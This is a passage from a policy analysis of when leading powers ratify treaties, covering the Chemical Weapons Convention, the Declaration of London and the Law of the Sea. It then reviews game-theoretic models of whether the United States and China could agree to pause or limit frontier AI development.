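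President George H. W. Bush signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. Supporters postponed a Senate vote in September 1996 because they were not sure of winning it. Other countries' ratifications then set a deadline for the Senate. The convention was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, which came at the end of October 1996, so the deadline was April 29, 1997. The Senate consented on April 24 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than required.

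Missing the deadline would have immediately denied the United States a seat on the council that runs the convention and barred Americans from working as inspectors. American companies would also have faced trade restrictions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists by how useful they are for making weapons. Parties may not trade the most dangerous ones with non-parties. A ban on trading chemicals on the second list with non-parties followed in April 2000, and exports of those on the third require a certificate stating how the buyer will use them.

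Senator Jack Reed warned that if the United States did not ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would fall under the same restrictions as Libya, Iraq and North Korea, and its companies could lose more than $600 million a year in sales, according to the Congressional Record (1997). The largest chemical trade association supported ratification. Its members had helped design the inspections and confidentiality rules, and some had let officials test the procedures in their plants. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, suggested that these companies mainly wanted to sell more chemicals to countries such as Iran, but conceded that they would face stricter export limits if the United States stayed out.

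Critics warned that the treaty would hurt other companies. Senator Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, said that about 230 small firms that made chemicals to order could not afford more lawyers and paperwork. The association of aerospace companies feared that inspectors would learn military and commercial secrets. According to the Congressional Record, another opponent put the direct cost to American industry at over $200 million a year. Reed answered that the treaty would affect fewer than 2,000 sites and that most would only have to fill in a two-page form each year.

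On these figures, the trade penalty alone might not have justified joining, because companies keep only part of their sales as profit. The military argument was stronger. In 1985 Congress had ordered the army to destroy nearly all of its chemical weapons, most of which were obsolete, so the United States was going to disarm whether or not it joined. The convention would require other countries to do the same. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that American forces did not need chemical weapons to deter or respond to an attack.

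### What chemical inspections cost the United States

The convention doesn't allow reservations, so the Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent. One capped the American contribution to the inspectors' budget. Another barred samples taken at American sites from leaving the country. Senator Sam Brownback feared that the convention's provision for sharing protective equipment would help Iran prepare for chemical warfare. Under a third condition, the United States could give certain countries only antidotes and medical treatment.

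Senators voted down five more conditions, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify the convention. Russia ratified it about six months after the United States did. Russia might have ratified even if the United States had waited, but American companies would have faced the trade restrictions in the meantime.

In 1998 Congress let the president refuse any inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention that might threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, and the Congressional Research Service reports that critics worried other countries would copy the American one. The United States therefore protected its secrets partly by weakening a right to inspect that it might have wanted to use against others.

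By the end of 2025, neither the United States nor any other party had ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2003 the American government accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of breaking the convention, but it did not request an inspection of any of them. American officials said that inspectors would probably miss hidden weapons and might wrongly clear a guilty country.

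The loss of secrets seems to have been smaller than opponents feared. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that inspections would put some trade secrets at risk but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing. By late 2003 nobody had been prosecuted for revealing confidential information from an inspection, though this is weak evidence because a company may never learn that an inspector has passed on what he saw. US dues to the inspectors' organisation were about $19 million for 2004.

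Destroying the weapons cost far more. The Pentagon's estimate rose from at most $2 billion in 1985 to $23.7 billion in 2002, and the army did not finish until July 2023. But most of that expense came from the 1985 law, so the United States would have had to pay it even without the convention.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Russia destroyed the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared, but it evidently kept others. In 2018 Russian agents poisoned a former spy in England with a type of nerve agent Moscow had never declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Even with this cheating, the convention was a reasonable bargain for the United States, which gave up weapons it did not want and got a large but incomplete reduction in other countries' stocks.

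### Britain and the Declaration of London

Before the First World War, Britain was the leading naval power and had the world's largest merchant fleet, which made it hard to choose what rules to support for stopping merchant ships. Strict limits would protect its merchant fleet if it stayed neutral in a war, but would hinder its navy if it was fighting.

In 1907 governments agreed to create an international court to decide disputes over captured ships and cargoes. Britain wanted clear rules for the court to apply, so it invited nine other powers to a conference in London. The resulting Declaration of London, signed in February 1909, had 71 articles. Most restated existing law, but Infoplease's *London, Declaration of* notes that the declaration was more generous to neutral countries than earlier rules.

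The Declaration of London divided cargoes into three groups. A navy could seize weapons on their way to an enemy, even through a neutral port. It could seize goods with both civilian and military uses, such as food and fuel, only if they were meant for the enemy's government or forces. In most cases, it also could not seize these goods if the ship was going to unload them at a neutral port first. It could not treat raw cotton, rubber and many other goods as war supplies. The declaration also barred blockades from closing off neutral ports.

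The British government supported the Declaration, and the House of Commons passed a bill to put the new court into effect. Many retired admirals and chambers of commerce objected. Some feared that the rules would weaken a British blockade, and others feared that an enemy could use them to seize food bound for Britain. The House of Lords rejected the bill in December 1911. Britain never ratified the Declaration, and it never came into force.

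When war began in August 1914, the United States asked both sides to follow the Declaration of London. Germany agreed on condition that its enemies did too. In *File No. 763.72112/126*, Walter Hines Page (1914), the American ambassador in London, forwarded a British note about a royal order setting out how far Britain would follow the declaration. Britain kept most of the text but wrote its own lists of forbidden goods and claimed the right to stop food and fuel bound for Germany through neutral ports such as Rotterdam.

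Britain kept adding to its contraband lists until the distinction between weapons and ordinary goods disappeared, according to American Foreign Relations' *Freedom of the Seas*. In March 1915, after Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, Britain set out to stop all German trade. It dropped what remained of the Declaration of London in July 1916.

Staying out gave Britain less freedom than this suggests. The Declaration applied only in wars where every country fighting had joined, and neither Belgium nor Serbia had signed it. Britain also justified the measures of March 1915 as retaliation for German crimes, which it could have done even if it had ratified. Its refusal to ratify helped mostly in the first seven months of the war, when Britain could rewrite the rules without breaking a treaty.

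The refusal did not prevent legal arguments either. In a note of October 1915, reprinted in *Nelson's history of the war*, the United States quoted the article protecting neutral ports and said it correctly stated the law as it stood before the Declaration. It added that Britain had adopted the article without changes in an order of October 1914, so Britain's voluntary acceptance of parts of the text supported the American argument.

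But Britain faced few diplomatic consequences. The American government protested for more than two years without cutting off supplies. American exports to Britain and its allies roughly quadrupled between 1914 and 1916, while exports to Germany almost stopped. Anger at Britain did help persuade Congress to approve a huge naval expansion in 1916. Congress also gave President Wilson powers to retaliate against British trade, but he did not use them. After the United States entered the war in April 1917, it helped tighten the blockade.

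Britain was also lucky that Germany treated Americans worse. Britain depended on American weapons and loans, so a serious quarrel with the United States could have been disastrous. But the British navy was only seizing cargoes, while German submarines were killing American passengers.

### The United States and the law of the sea

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea sets rules for almost everything countries do at sea, including how far from the coast they control fishing and where foreign warships may sail. About 170 parties have joined it. The United States voted against the finished text in 1982, mainly because of its rules on mining the deep seabed.

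The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the seabed beyond national control as the common heritage of mankind, and companies need a contract from the International Seabed Authority to mine there. The original rules could have required them to share technology with the Authority's own mining enterprise. President Reagan refused those terms, but in March 1983 he announced that the United States would follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation, and would claim the 200-mile economic zone it allows. The United States has treated most of these rules as customary law ever since.

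Other governments rewrote the seabed mining rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1994, largely to satisfy the United States. They removed the duty to share technology and promised the United States a permanent seat on the International Seabed Authority's council if it joined. President Clinton sent the convention to the Senate that year. The navy, oil companies and the main business associations have supported it since then, but the full Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators said they would oppose it, enough to block ratification.

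For many years the refusal did the United States little harm. Its warships sailed where they had before, and American companies could get around it. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin obtained seabed contracts from the Authority through a British subsidiary sponsored by the British government. The continental shelf has been a more lasting problem. In December 2023 the United States claimed about a million square kilometres of seabed beyond its economic zone, using the convention's method for drawing the boundary. Russia and China objected that it was taking a benefit of a treaty it had not joined.

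### American seabed mining since 2025

Congress passed a law in 1980 that lets American companies apply to mine the international seabed. Congress expected the United States to join the convention eventually, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations* (2026). The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the system, issued some exploration licences but never a permit for commercial mining.

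In April 2025, President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up permitting for seabed mining. Days later, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. The seabed there is covered with lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt and other metals. In January 2026, NOAA began accepting a single application for both exploration and mining, according to its *Deep Seabed Mining*.

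NOAA expects to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify The Metals Company's combined application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Certification would lead to an environmental review and more public comments but would not allow mining to begin, PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains. A NOAA official has promised the first mining permit within 12 months, according to Van Dyke in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

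Alberts and Alegría calculate in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that companies have already applied for or received American rights to an area of the zone about half the size of the area the Authority has set aside for mining. Some of these claims overlap with areas that the Authority has contracted out or reserved to benefit developing countries. NOAA told Alberts and Alegría that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, which countries may exercise with reasonable regard for others.

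Most other governments disagree. China said in 2025 that Trump's order violated international law, and that July the Authority's council asked for an investigation into whether its contractors were breaking their obligations. Forty-six countries want a halt to deep-sea mining, up from about 40 that supported a moratorium in March 2026 (Duran, 2026, *TMC Clears US Permit Hurdle Amid Deep-Sea Mining Debate*). None of this has stopped the American applications. Conservation groups may have a better chance of stopping them in American courts. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced that they sued in September over an exploration application that NOAA had certified.

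The more serious penalty may be commercial. The convention forbids its parties to recognise mining rights claimed outside its system. The Metals Company says it may use existing processing plants overseas, and most of the countries where it could do so are parties to the convention. A bank or buyer might also hesitate over metal whose ownership another company could dispute. A contract from the Authority would avoid this problem, although the Authority has not yet finished its mining rules and has never approved commercial mining.

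The United States also risks weakening its position on the convention's navigation rules, which it relies on when it sends warships through waters that China claims. China could answer that a country that ignores the seabed rules has no right to insist on the others. So far this harm is hypothetical. The gains are uncertain too, because nobody has yet mined the deep seabed on a commercial scale. The metals would help American manufacturers depend less on China, which refined 78% of the world's cobalt in 2024, but only if someone can collect and process them at a reasonable price.

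### When a good bargain is not enough

In both treaties it joined, the United States asked other countries to accept a restriction that it had largely accepted already. It had banned most CFC sprays nine years before the Montreal Protocol and decided to destroy its chemical weapons twelve years before the Senate vote. By contrast, Kyoto would have required expensive changes at home, and the Declaration of London would have restricted Britain's best weapon against Germany.

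The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention but not the Law of the Sea Convention, although its armed forces and large companies supported both and it already follows most of the sea treaty's rules. One likely reason is that the chemical treaty set a date after which countries that stayed out would be worse off. The Law of the Sea Convention has no such date, and the United States already has the navigation rights it values most. Some senators also object on principle to an international body that controls seabed mining and collects payments from it, so a deadline might not have been enough.

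Five cases are too few to separate these causes with any confidence, especially because companies tend to support a treaty when it places little burden on their country. The table shows how the causes overlap across the cases.

| Agreement | Leader | Net benefit of joining | Penalty for staying out | Domestic industry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | United States | Very large | Loss of trade in CFCs | Largest producer in favour from 1986 | Joined |
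| Kyoto Protocol | United States | Negative on leading estimates | Criticism only | Mostly opposed | Signed, never ratified |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | United States | Positive, as others had to disarm too | Trade limits and no council seat, from a fixed date | Large chemical companies in favour, some others worried | Joined four days before the deadline |
| Declaration of London | Britain | Positive as a neutral, negative at war | American protests | Many chambers of commerce opposed | Signed, never ratified |
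| Law of the Sea Convention | United States | Probably positive since 1994 | Disputed seabed rights and no council seat | Mostly in favour | Never joined |

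## How the size of a lead changes the choice

We cannot test whether the United States would have ratified the nuclear test ban with a smaller lead. In a formal model, a researcher can change the lead and hold everything else fixed, but the model reduces an AI race to a handful of numbers, most of which nobody can measure. Such models can still show which assumptions matter, and two recent ones produce opposite results for a large lead.

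### A lead as a reason to stay out

Aarne and Petrie, who proposed the tamper-proof processor that rivals might come to trust, also analysed when two powers would enter an AI agreement and keep it. They set the value of the agreement at 1 for each side. A country that races instead can expect

*U* × (1 − *p*) × *q*

where *U* is the value of winning the race compared with the agreement, *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and *q* is the country's chance of winning if it doesn't. Losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A country should join if the product is below 1.

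In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Joining is better than racing if the country's chance of winning is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. The table shows the value of racing for leaders with different chances of winning.

| Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing at 10% risk | Value of racing at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 74% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
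| 80% | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| 95% | 1.28 | 1.14 |

A leader with an 80% chance of winning would stay out at a 10% risk and join at a 20% risk. It would change its mind at about 17%. Aarne and Petrie write that such a leader might plausibly join, which is true, but not on the numbers in their own example. Once the risk passes one in three, even a leader certain of winning should join. (They give this limit as 1 ÷ *U*, or two in three, but their formula implies 1 − 1 ÷ *U*.)

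A leader that refuses equal terms might accept better ones. At a 10% risk, the 80% leader needs an agreement worth 1.08 to it, and equal terms give it only 1. Its rival can expect only 0.27 from the race, so the rival can concede a lot and still gain from an agreement. The two sides together get 2 from the agreement and 1.35 from the race, so if they could divide the benefits freely, some division would suit both, however large the lead. In practice, a rival may refuse on principle to sign a treaty that confirms its second place.

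The threshold depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning were worth 2, a leader should stay out whenever its chance of winning was above 56%. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put the figure between 2 and 10, while one that mostly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1.

They also admit that losing to a rival is probably better than extinction. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, racing would be less frightening, and the threshold would fall from 74% to 68%.

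### A lead as a reason to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when it is in a country's own interest to pause work on superintelligence. The model again has two countries, a leader and a laggard, and each chooses to race or to pause. A country that pauses takes every precaution and moves more slowly, but it can still win.

If the laggard pauses, the leader should pause too when

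*C* ≥ [*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (1 − *e*⁻ᴮ) × (leader's chance of losing) − 1

The symbols mean the following:

- *C* is the cost of a catastrophe, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A loser that survives gets 1 − *W*, so at 1 the winner takes everything.
- *s* is the chance that a country that wins by racing avoids catastrophe. A country that wins after pausing always avoids it.
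- *B* measures how much a country gains by racing while its rival pauses. It equals (1 − *s*) ÷ σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take.
- The leader's chance of losing is its chance when both countries make the same choice.

Roussel and colleagues set *s* at 0.85, a 15% risk of catastrophe. If *W* is 1 and *e*⁻ᴮ is, for illustration, 0.5 (close to the value in one of their charts), racing against a paused rival doubles a country's odds of winning. The first two factors multiply to 3.33.

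For a leader with an 80% chance of winning, the formula gives 3.33 × 0.2 − 1, or −0.33. A cost can't be negative, so this leader should always pause if its rival does. Racing would raise its chance of winning from 80% to 89%, but the 15% risk would reduce its chance of winning safely to 76%.

A leader with a 55% chance has more to gain. Racing would raise its chance to 71%, or 60% after allowing for the risk. It should pause only if *C* is at least 0.5. Racing would raise the laggard's chance from 20% to 33%, and the laggard should pause only if *C* is at least 1.67.

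There is a similar formula for a country whose rival races. With the same inputs, the four thresholds for *C* are:

| | Leader 80%, laggard 20% | Leader 55%, laggard 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard pauses | 0 | 0.50 |
| Laggard pauses if the leader pauses | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Leader pauses even if the laggard races | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Laggard pauses even if the leader races | 3.53 | 2.12 |

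A large lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and an agreement harder to reach. Suppose *C* is 1. With an 80% chance of winning, the leader would pause whatever the laggard did, so the laggard would take advantage by racing. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". If the leader's chance were 55%, both countries would pause if each trusted the other to, which is the trust dilemma again.

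### Why the two models disagree

The two models differ in whether the leader keeps its advantage under an agreement. Aarne and Petrie assume that each side gets a payoff of 1 from the agreement, however far ahead it was. A bigger lead makes racing more valuable but doesn't change the value of the agreement, so the leader has more to lose by joining. Roussel and colleagues assume that the leader keeps its advantage, so a leader with an 80% chance of winning still has an 80% chance if both countries pause.

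We can check this by putting the second assumption into the first model. If the agreement removed the risk and left the odds unchanged, it would be worth 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2, to the 80% leader. Racing would still be worth 1.08. The leader would now prefer the agreement at any level of risk above zero, because it would lose nothing by joining.

A common ceiling on computing power is closer to the first model, because a rival below the ceiling can keep adding computing power until it reaches it. The "speed limit" Amodei has described would slow both countries equally, so it is closer to the second. A large lead is therefore a reason to oppose the ceiling and support the speed limit.

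The models also differ on who has to make concessions. In the first, the laggard must offer something to bring in a leader that is far ahead, while in the second, the leader must make restraint worthwhile for a laggard that might otherwise gamble. The leader can do this by sharing the benefits of winning. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the 20% laggard's threshold roughly halves, from 1.67 to 0.87. A leader that wants its rival to stop may therefore have to credibly promise it a fair share of those benefits.

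The second model probably underestimates how much a country loses by pausing while its rival races. With the numbers above, a leader that paused while the laggard raced would still win two times out of three. That is reasonable for a country that slows down to be careful, but not for one that has stopped training new models. If racing against a paused rival guaranteed victory, the thresholds for pausing alongside a rival would rise to 0.33 for the 80% leader, 2 for the 55% leader and 4.33 for the 20% laggard. The 80% leader would still be more willing to pause than the 55% leader, but every country would need to fear catastrophe much more before pausing. A stricter pause also makes a secret violation more valuable, so it becomes more important to detect violations in time.

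### How an agreement runs out of time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long a paused leader has to detect a rival's cheating. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

The year the follower would need to catch up gets shorter while the agreement is in force. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and that computing power doubles every six months. Their models stay the same, so the visible gap does too, but the added computing power would let a country that decided to cheat move faster. After one year of compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months.

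Inspectors must find a secret programme within this window. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout 3.2 and an open race 1. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. Cheating is no longer better than cooperating once the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1), or about 32%. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the same chance of detection, and each country has to pay for the extra work.

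Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the example, the cost reaches that limit when the window is 6.9 months long, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for them. The date moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
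|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |
| Leader would get 60% of the control in an open race, not 50% | 2.9 |

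The last two rows show two kinds of lead. A lead in time or computing power helps the agreement because the leader has longer to respond, but a lead in bargaining power hurts it. If the leader would get 60% of the control in an open race, its gain from cooperating rises from 1.5 to 1.62, but the follower's gain falls to 1.38 and the follower is more tempted to break out. As in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the follower is more likely than the leader to break the agreement.

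The lead needed to start the agreement depends on the follower's computing power. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, the lead would have to be at least 11.6 months if both had equal computing power, 7.3 months if the follower had half as much, and 4.9 months if it had a quarter. The measured American lead of six to eight months is in the middle of that range. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much computing power for training as China, which by the same formula would reduce the required lead to little more than two months. On these assumptions an agreement is possible now, but it would become harder if China closed the gap in chips.

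Gan also compares ways to slow the follower. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread would add about three months to the initial 12, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add a little over one. Better security at American companies might therefore add more time than tighter chip controls, although Gan does not estimate the cost of either. Because growing computing power shortens the window, a treaty that also froze each side's stock of chips would keep the window from shrinking.

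A leader should be cautious about the 32%, because it only makes cheating a bad bet. A rival that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, and a government that sees a breakout as a mortal danger would hardly accept those odds. To hold the rival's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, the two countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for in the example.

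But Gan may be too pessimistic in counting the leader as beaten once the follower passes the leader's frozen models. In the same simulation, a leader that never noticed the cheating and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts, because its research is fast enough to retake the lead. Being overtaken is disastrous only if the rival can do something decisive with a temporary advantage.

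The exact dates mean little because, as Gan acknowledges, the payoffs and monitoring costs were chosen for illustration. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with the much higher ones in the simulation, an open race becomes so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. With a lower risk from the same simulation, the agreement collapses almost at once because neither side gains enough from cooperating. Gan's more convincing finding is that an agreement that lets chips accumulate gets harder to enforce, even if everyone obeys it.

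### Hidden models and slow detection

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia study whether rivals could hold back without a treaty. They model two companies, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They assume that safety research advances at a steady pace, and that a company that develops its AI models faster than that exposes both companies to a disaster that would end their profits.

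Both companies can hold back if the danger is great enough. Suppose each unit of progress raises a company's own profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the speed of an all-out race. The companies will then always race if the effective rate of disaster during a race is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, endless racing is no longer stable. If safety research moved at nine-tenths of racing speed, these limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint would be possible at much lower levels of danger.

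In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, however, restraint means the leader gives up its entire lead. The company ahead waits while the one behind races until they are level, and then both move at the pace of safety research. The leader will wait only if the danger is high, safety research is not too far behind, and it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. In one example, if the rival never reciprocated, a company slightly ahead would get a payoff of 0.340 from pausing and 0.345 from racing, so it would race.

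Companies usually have better models than the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before each company can see what the other has built. During the delay, a company can race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot undo. If safety research moves at half the speed of racing, a six-month delay lets the company that races gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. If the danger is too low, the companies race however short the delay is, and if it is high enough, they hold back however long the delay is. Between those levels, they hold back only if the delay is below some limit. With a constant risk of disaster and the profit figures above, that limit becomes about seven times as long when the disaster rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

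A leading power could conclude from this that it should want to see its rival's unreleased models and expect its rival to want the same. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on its progress before release.

Slow detection can also keep a race going when both sides would like to end it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two identical companies that each decide when to stop for good. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay, so a company that stops first falls behind until its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, neither wants to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes.

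If we read the paper's unit of time as a year, the limit on the average delay in its main example is 15 years, and any shorter delay is enough for both companies to stop eventually. But the same numbers imply a 63% chance of disaster in the first year of racing, which gives the companies a very strong reason to stop. If the disaster rate is only just high enough for them to want a joint stop, the limit falls to about five years.

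Distrust does more damage than slow news that a rival has stopped. Suppose each company thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If the news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, both can still agree to stop on the same day. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first is worth the risk. Between those thresholds, every equilibrium is a race that never ends. The news travels fast enough to make each company prefer to keep racing until the other has visibly stopped, which prevents a joint stop, but too slowly to protect a company that stops first. Modest improvements in monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. This strange result comes from one set of numbers, but negotiators should at least not assume that every improvement in monitoring helps.

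This model assumes the two companies are identical, so it cannot show how a lead would change their behaviour. A leader would presumably find it easier to stop first, because it could lose some time before its rival noticed without falling behind.

### Whether danger slows a race at all

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race has begun, a greater risk of catastrophe does not make restraint more attractive, as it does in the models so far. If a catastrophe would harm both countries equally, no matter who caused it, a country cannot protect itself by waiting while its rival goes ahead. The possible harm counts equally against acting and waiting, so it does not affect the choice. Each country then deploys its system to avoid coming second, however terrible the possible disaster. Tan expects even a serious accident to change nothing, because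 the prize for winning would be as large as before.

The disagreement is mostly about whether one country's caution makes anyone safer. Roussel and colleagues assume that it does, because a country that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. A leader's position should be somewhere in between, depending partly on the size of its lead. A country that is eight months ahead has some time before its rival can build anything as dangerous, and its caution reduces the risk during that time, but a country level with its rival has no such period.

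Tan's argument also applies to a country acting alone. An agreement that stopped the rival as well would change the comparison. Tan proposes making developers pay for the harm they cause and sharing the prize between winner and loser. Sharing the prize would have the same effect as lowering *W*.

### What the models leave out

Each of these models treats a country or company as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for the United States, where a party that has to win an election every four years may prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interest. The American reversal of January 2025 could not occur in any of the models, because it followed an election and not a change in the lead. The models also leave out the Senate, which must approve US treaties.

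They also have only two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this because computing power and talent are concentrated in very few places, but they expect more competitors would make pausing harder. With a third country outside the agreement, the leader would also have to consider its lead over that country, and a pause that was safe against China might not be safe against both.

Most of the models also end when someone wins the race. Gan's main case assumes that the first country to finish somehow removes the danger from the other's programme. Under that assumption, a 24-month joint pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% in a full-speed race to 7%. If the follower instead carries on and finishes its own system, the risk after the same pause is 79%. A leader that expects winning to make it safe should therefore ask how it would stop everyone else afterwards.

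The inputs are even more disputed than the assumptions. Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and raise it to 10% because they expect an uncontrolled race to be more dangerous. Roussel and colleagues use 15%, based on surveys that asked about a wider range of disasters. Gan's main simulation uses 75% for a single country developing at full speed, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Aarne and Petrie's formula, a leader certain to win should refuse an agreement if the risk is 10% or 15% and join if it is 75%.

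Governments act on what they believe, even if it is false. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, which would favour a pause. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of this evidence predates Trump's return to office, and they concede that competition still dominates. Their model also assumes that the United States and China consider catastrophe equally bad. If one country feared it more, the thresholds above would differ between the two, and neither might know the other's.

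Finally, none of these models converts the lead that analysts measure into the chance of winning used in their formulas. A lead of six to eight months could give the United States an 80% chance of winning if AI is about to improve very suddenly, or 55% if the race lasts another ten years and China catches up in chips. Aarne and Petrie's threshold lies between these two figures. Even if Trump were correct that the lead is a year or more, he would still have to say how likely a year's lead makes the United States to win.

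## How far the past cases carry over to frontier AI

Past treaties are better evidence than formal models of how leading powers behave, but none of them limited anything quite like frontier AI. The most important difference is probably that a limit on training frontier models, unlike a mine ban, can't achieve much of its purpose without the United States.

### Whether the agreement needs the leader

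Each country that gives up landmines makes its own fields and its neighbours' safer, even if the largest armies keep their mines. A limit on frontier training differs because the danger comes mainly from the most capable model anyone has built. If 190 countries stay below the limit and one exceeds it, the dangerous model still exists. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because everyone's safety depends on whoever takes the least care.

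The United States holds roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If every country except the United States and China accepted a ceiling on training runs, it would cover about a tenth of that capacity and few, if any, of the runs large enough to reach it.

The closest past case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States, Britain and Japan owned most of the world's modern battleships, so a treaty among the other navies would have been pointless. But the United States could respond to an oversized Japanese fleet by building more ships. If a Chinese company released a model that helped people make a biological weapon, a better American model might not undo the damage.

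A leader has a stronger veto when an agreement can't work without it. The countries that wrote the mine ban could refuse American demands and still get most of what they wanted. Negotiators on a training limit would have to keep changing the text until the United States accepted it, or give up. The United States would have a fair chance of getting a high limit or stricter inspections of Chinese sites if it asked for them.

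But if the United States refused a limit on frontier AI, it would also lose an advantage it had outside the humanitarian treaties. More than 160 countries gave up antipersonnel mines, which might have injured American soldiers, while the United States stayed free to send mines to Ukraine. China, its main rival in AI, would not hold back while American companies trained whatever they liked. An American government that hopes to stay free while others hold back is overestimating what it would gain by staying out.

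China has almost the same veto. It has far less computing power, but its models trail by only six to eight months, so a limit without China would not protect anyone for long. An agreement therefore needs the consent of both countries. The veto helps a government bargain only if that government wants some agreement in the end.

Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry internationally when it can regulate at home. This argument holds for the harm American models might do, but American law can't limit Chinese models.

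Some AI agreements depend much less on whether the leader joins. Countries can share accident reports, for example, or set common rules for the AI that their own hospitals and police use. Each new member makes such an agreement a little more useful, as with the landmine ban, and a leader can stay out and still benefit somewhat. But these agreements would not limit the most capable models.

### Autonomous weapons

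Autonomous weapons are more like mines than like frontier models, because a country that gives them up spares the people its own forces might have attacked by mistake, whatever Russia or the United States does. A treaty among willing states is therefore more plausible for autonomous weapons than for frontier models.

In 2019 Bergstrom thought such a treaty would achieve little. Armies around the world had used mines for decades, but only the most advanced militaries seemed likely to have autonomous weapons for some time, and they would refuse to join. This argument has become weaker, because a ban among countries without the most advanced militaries achieves more as more countries become able to build or buy these weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* mentions concerns about weapons with autonomous features in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.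 Anews reported that the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons that target people.

The main argument for leaving the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is that any party can block a text there. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The November conference did not adopt even this plan and agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions suggest that a willing group could finish a strict treaty in less time.

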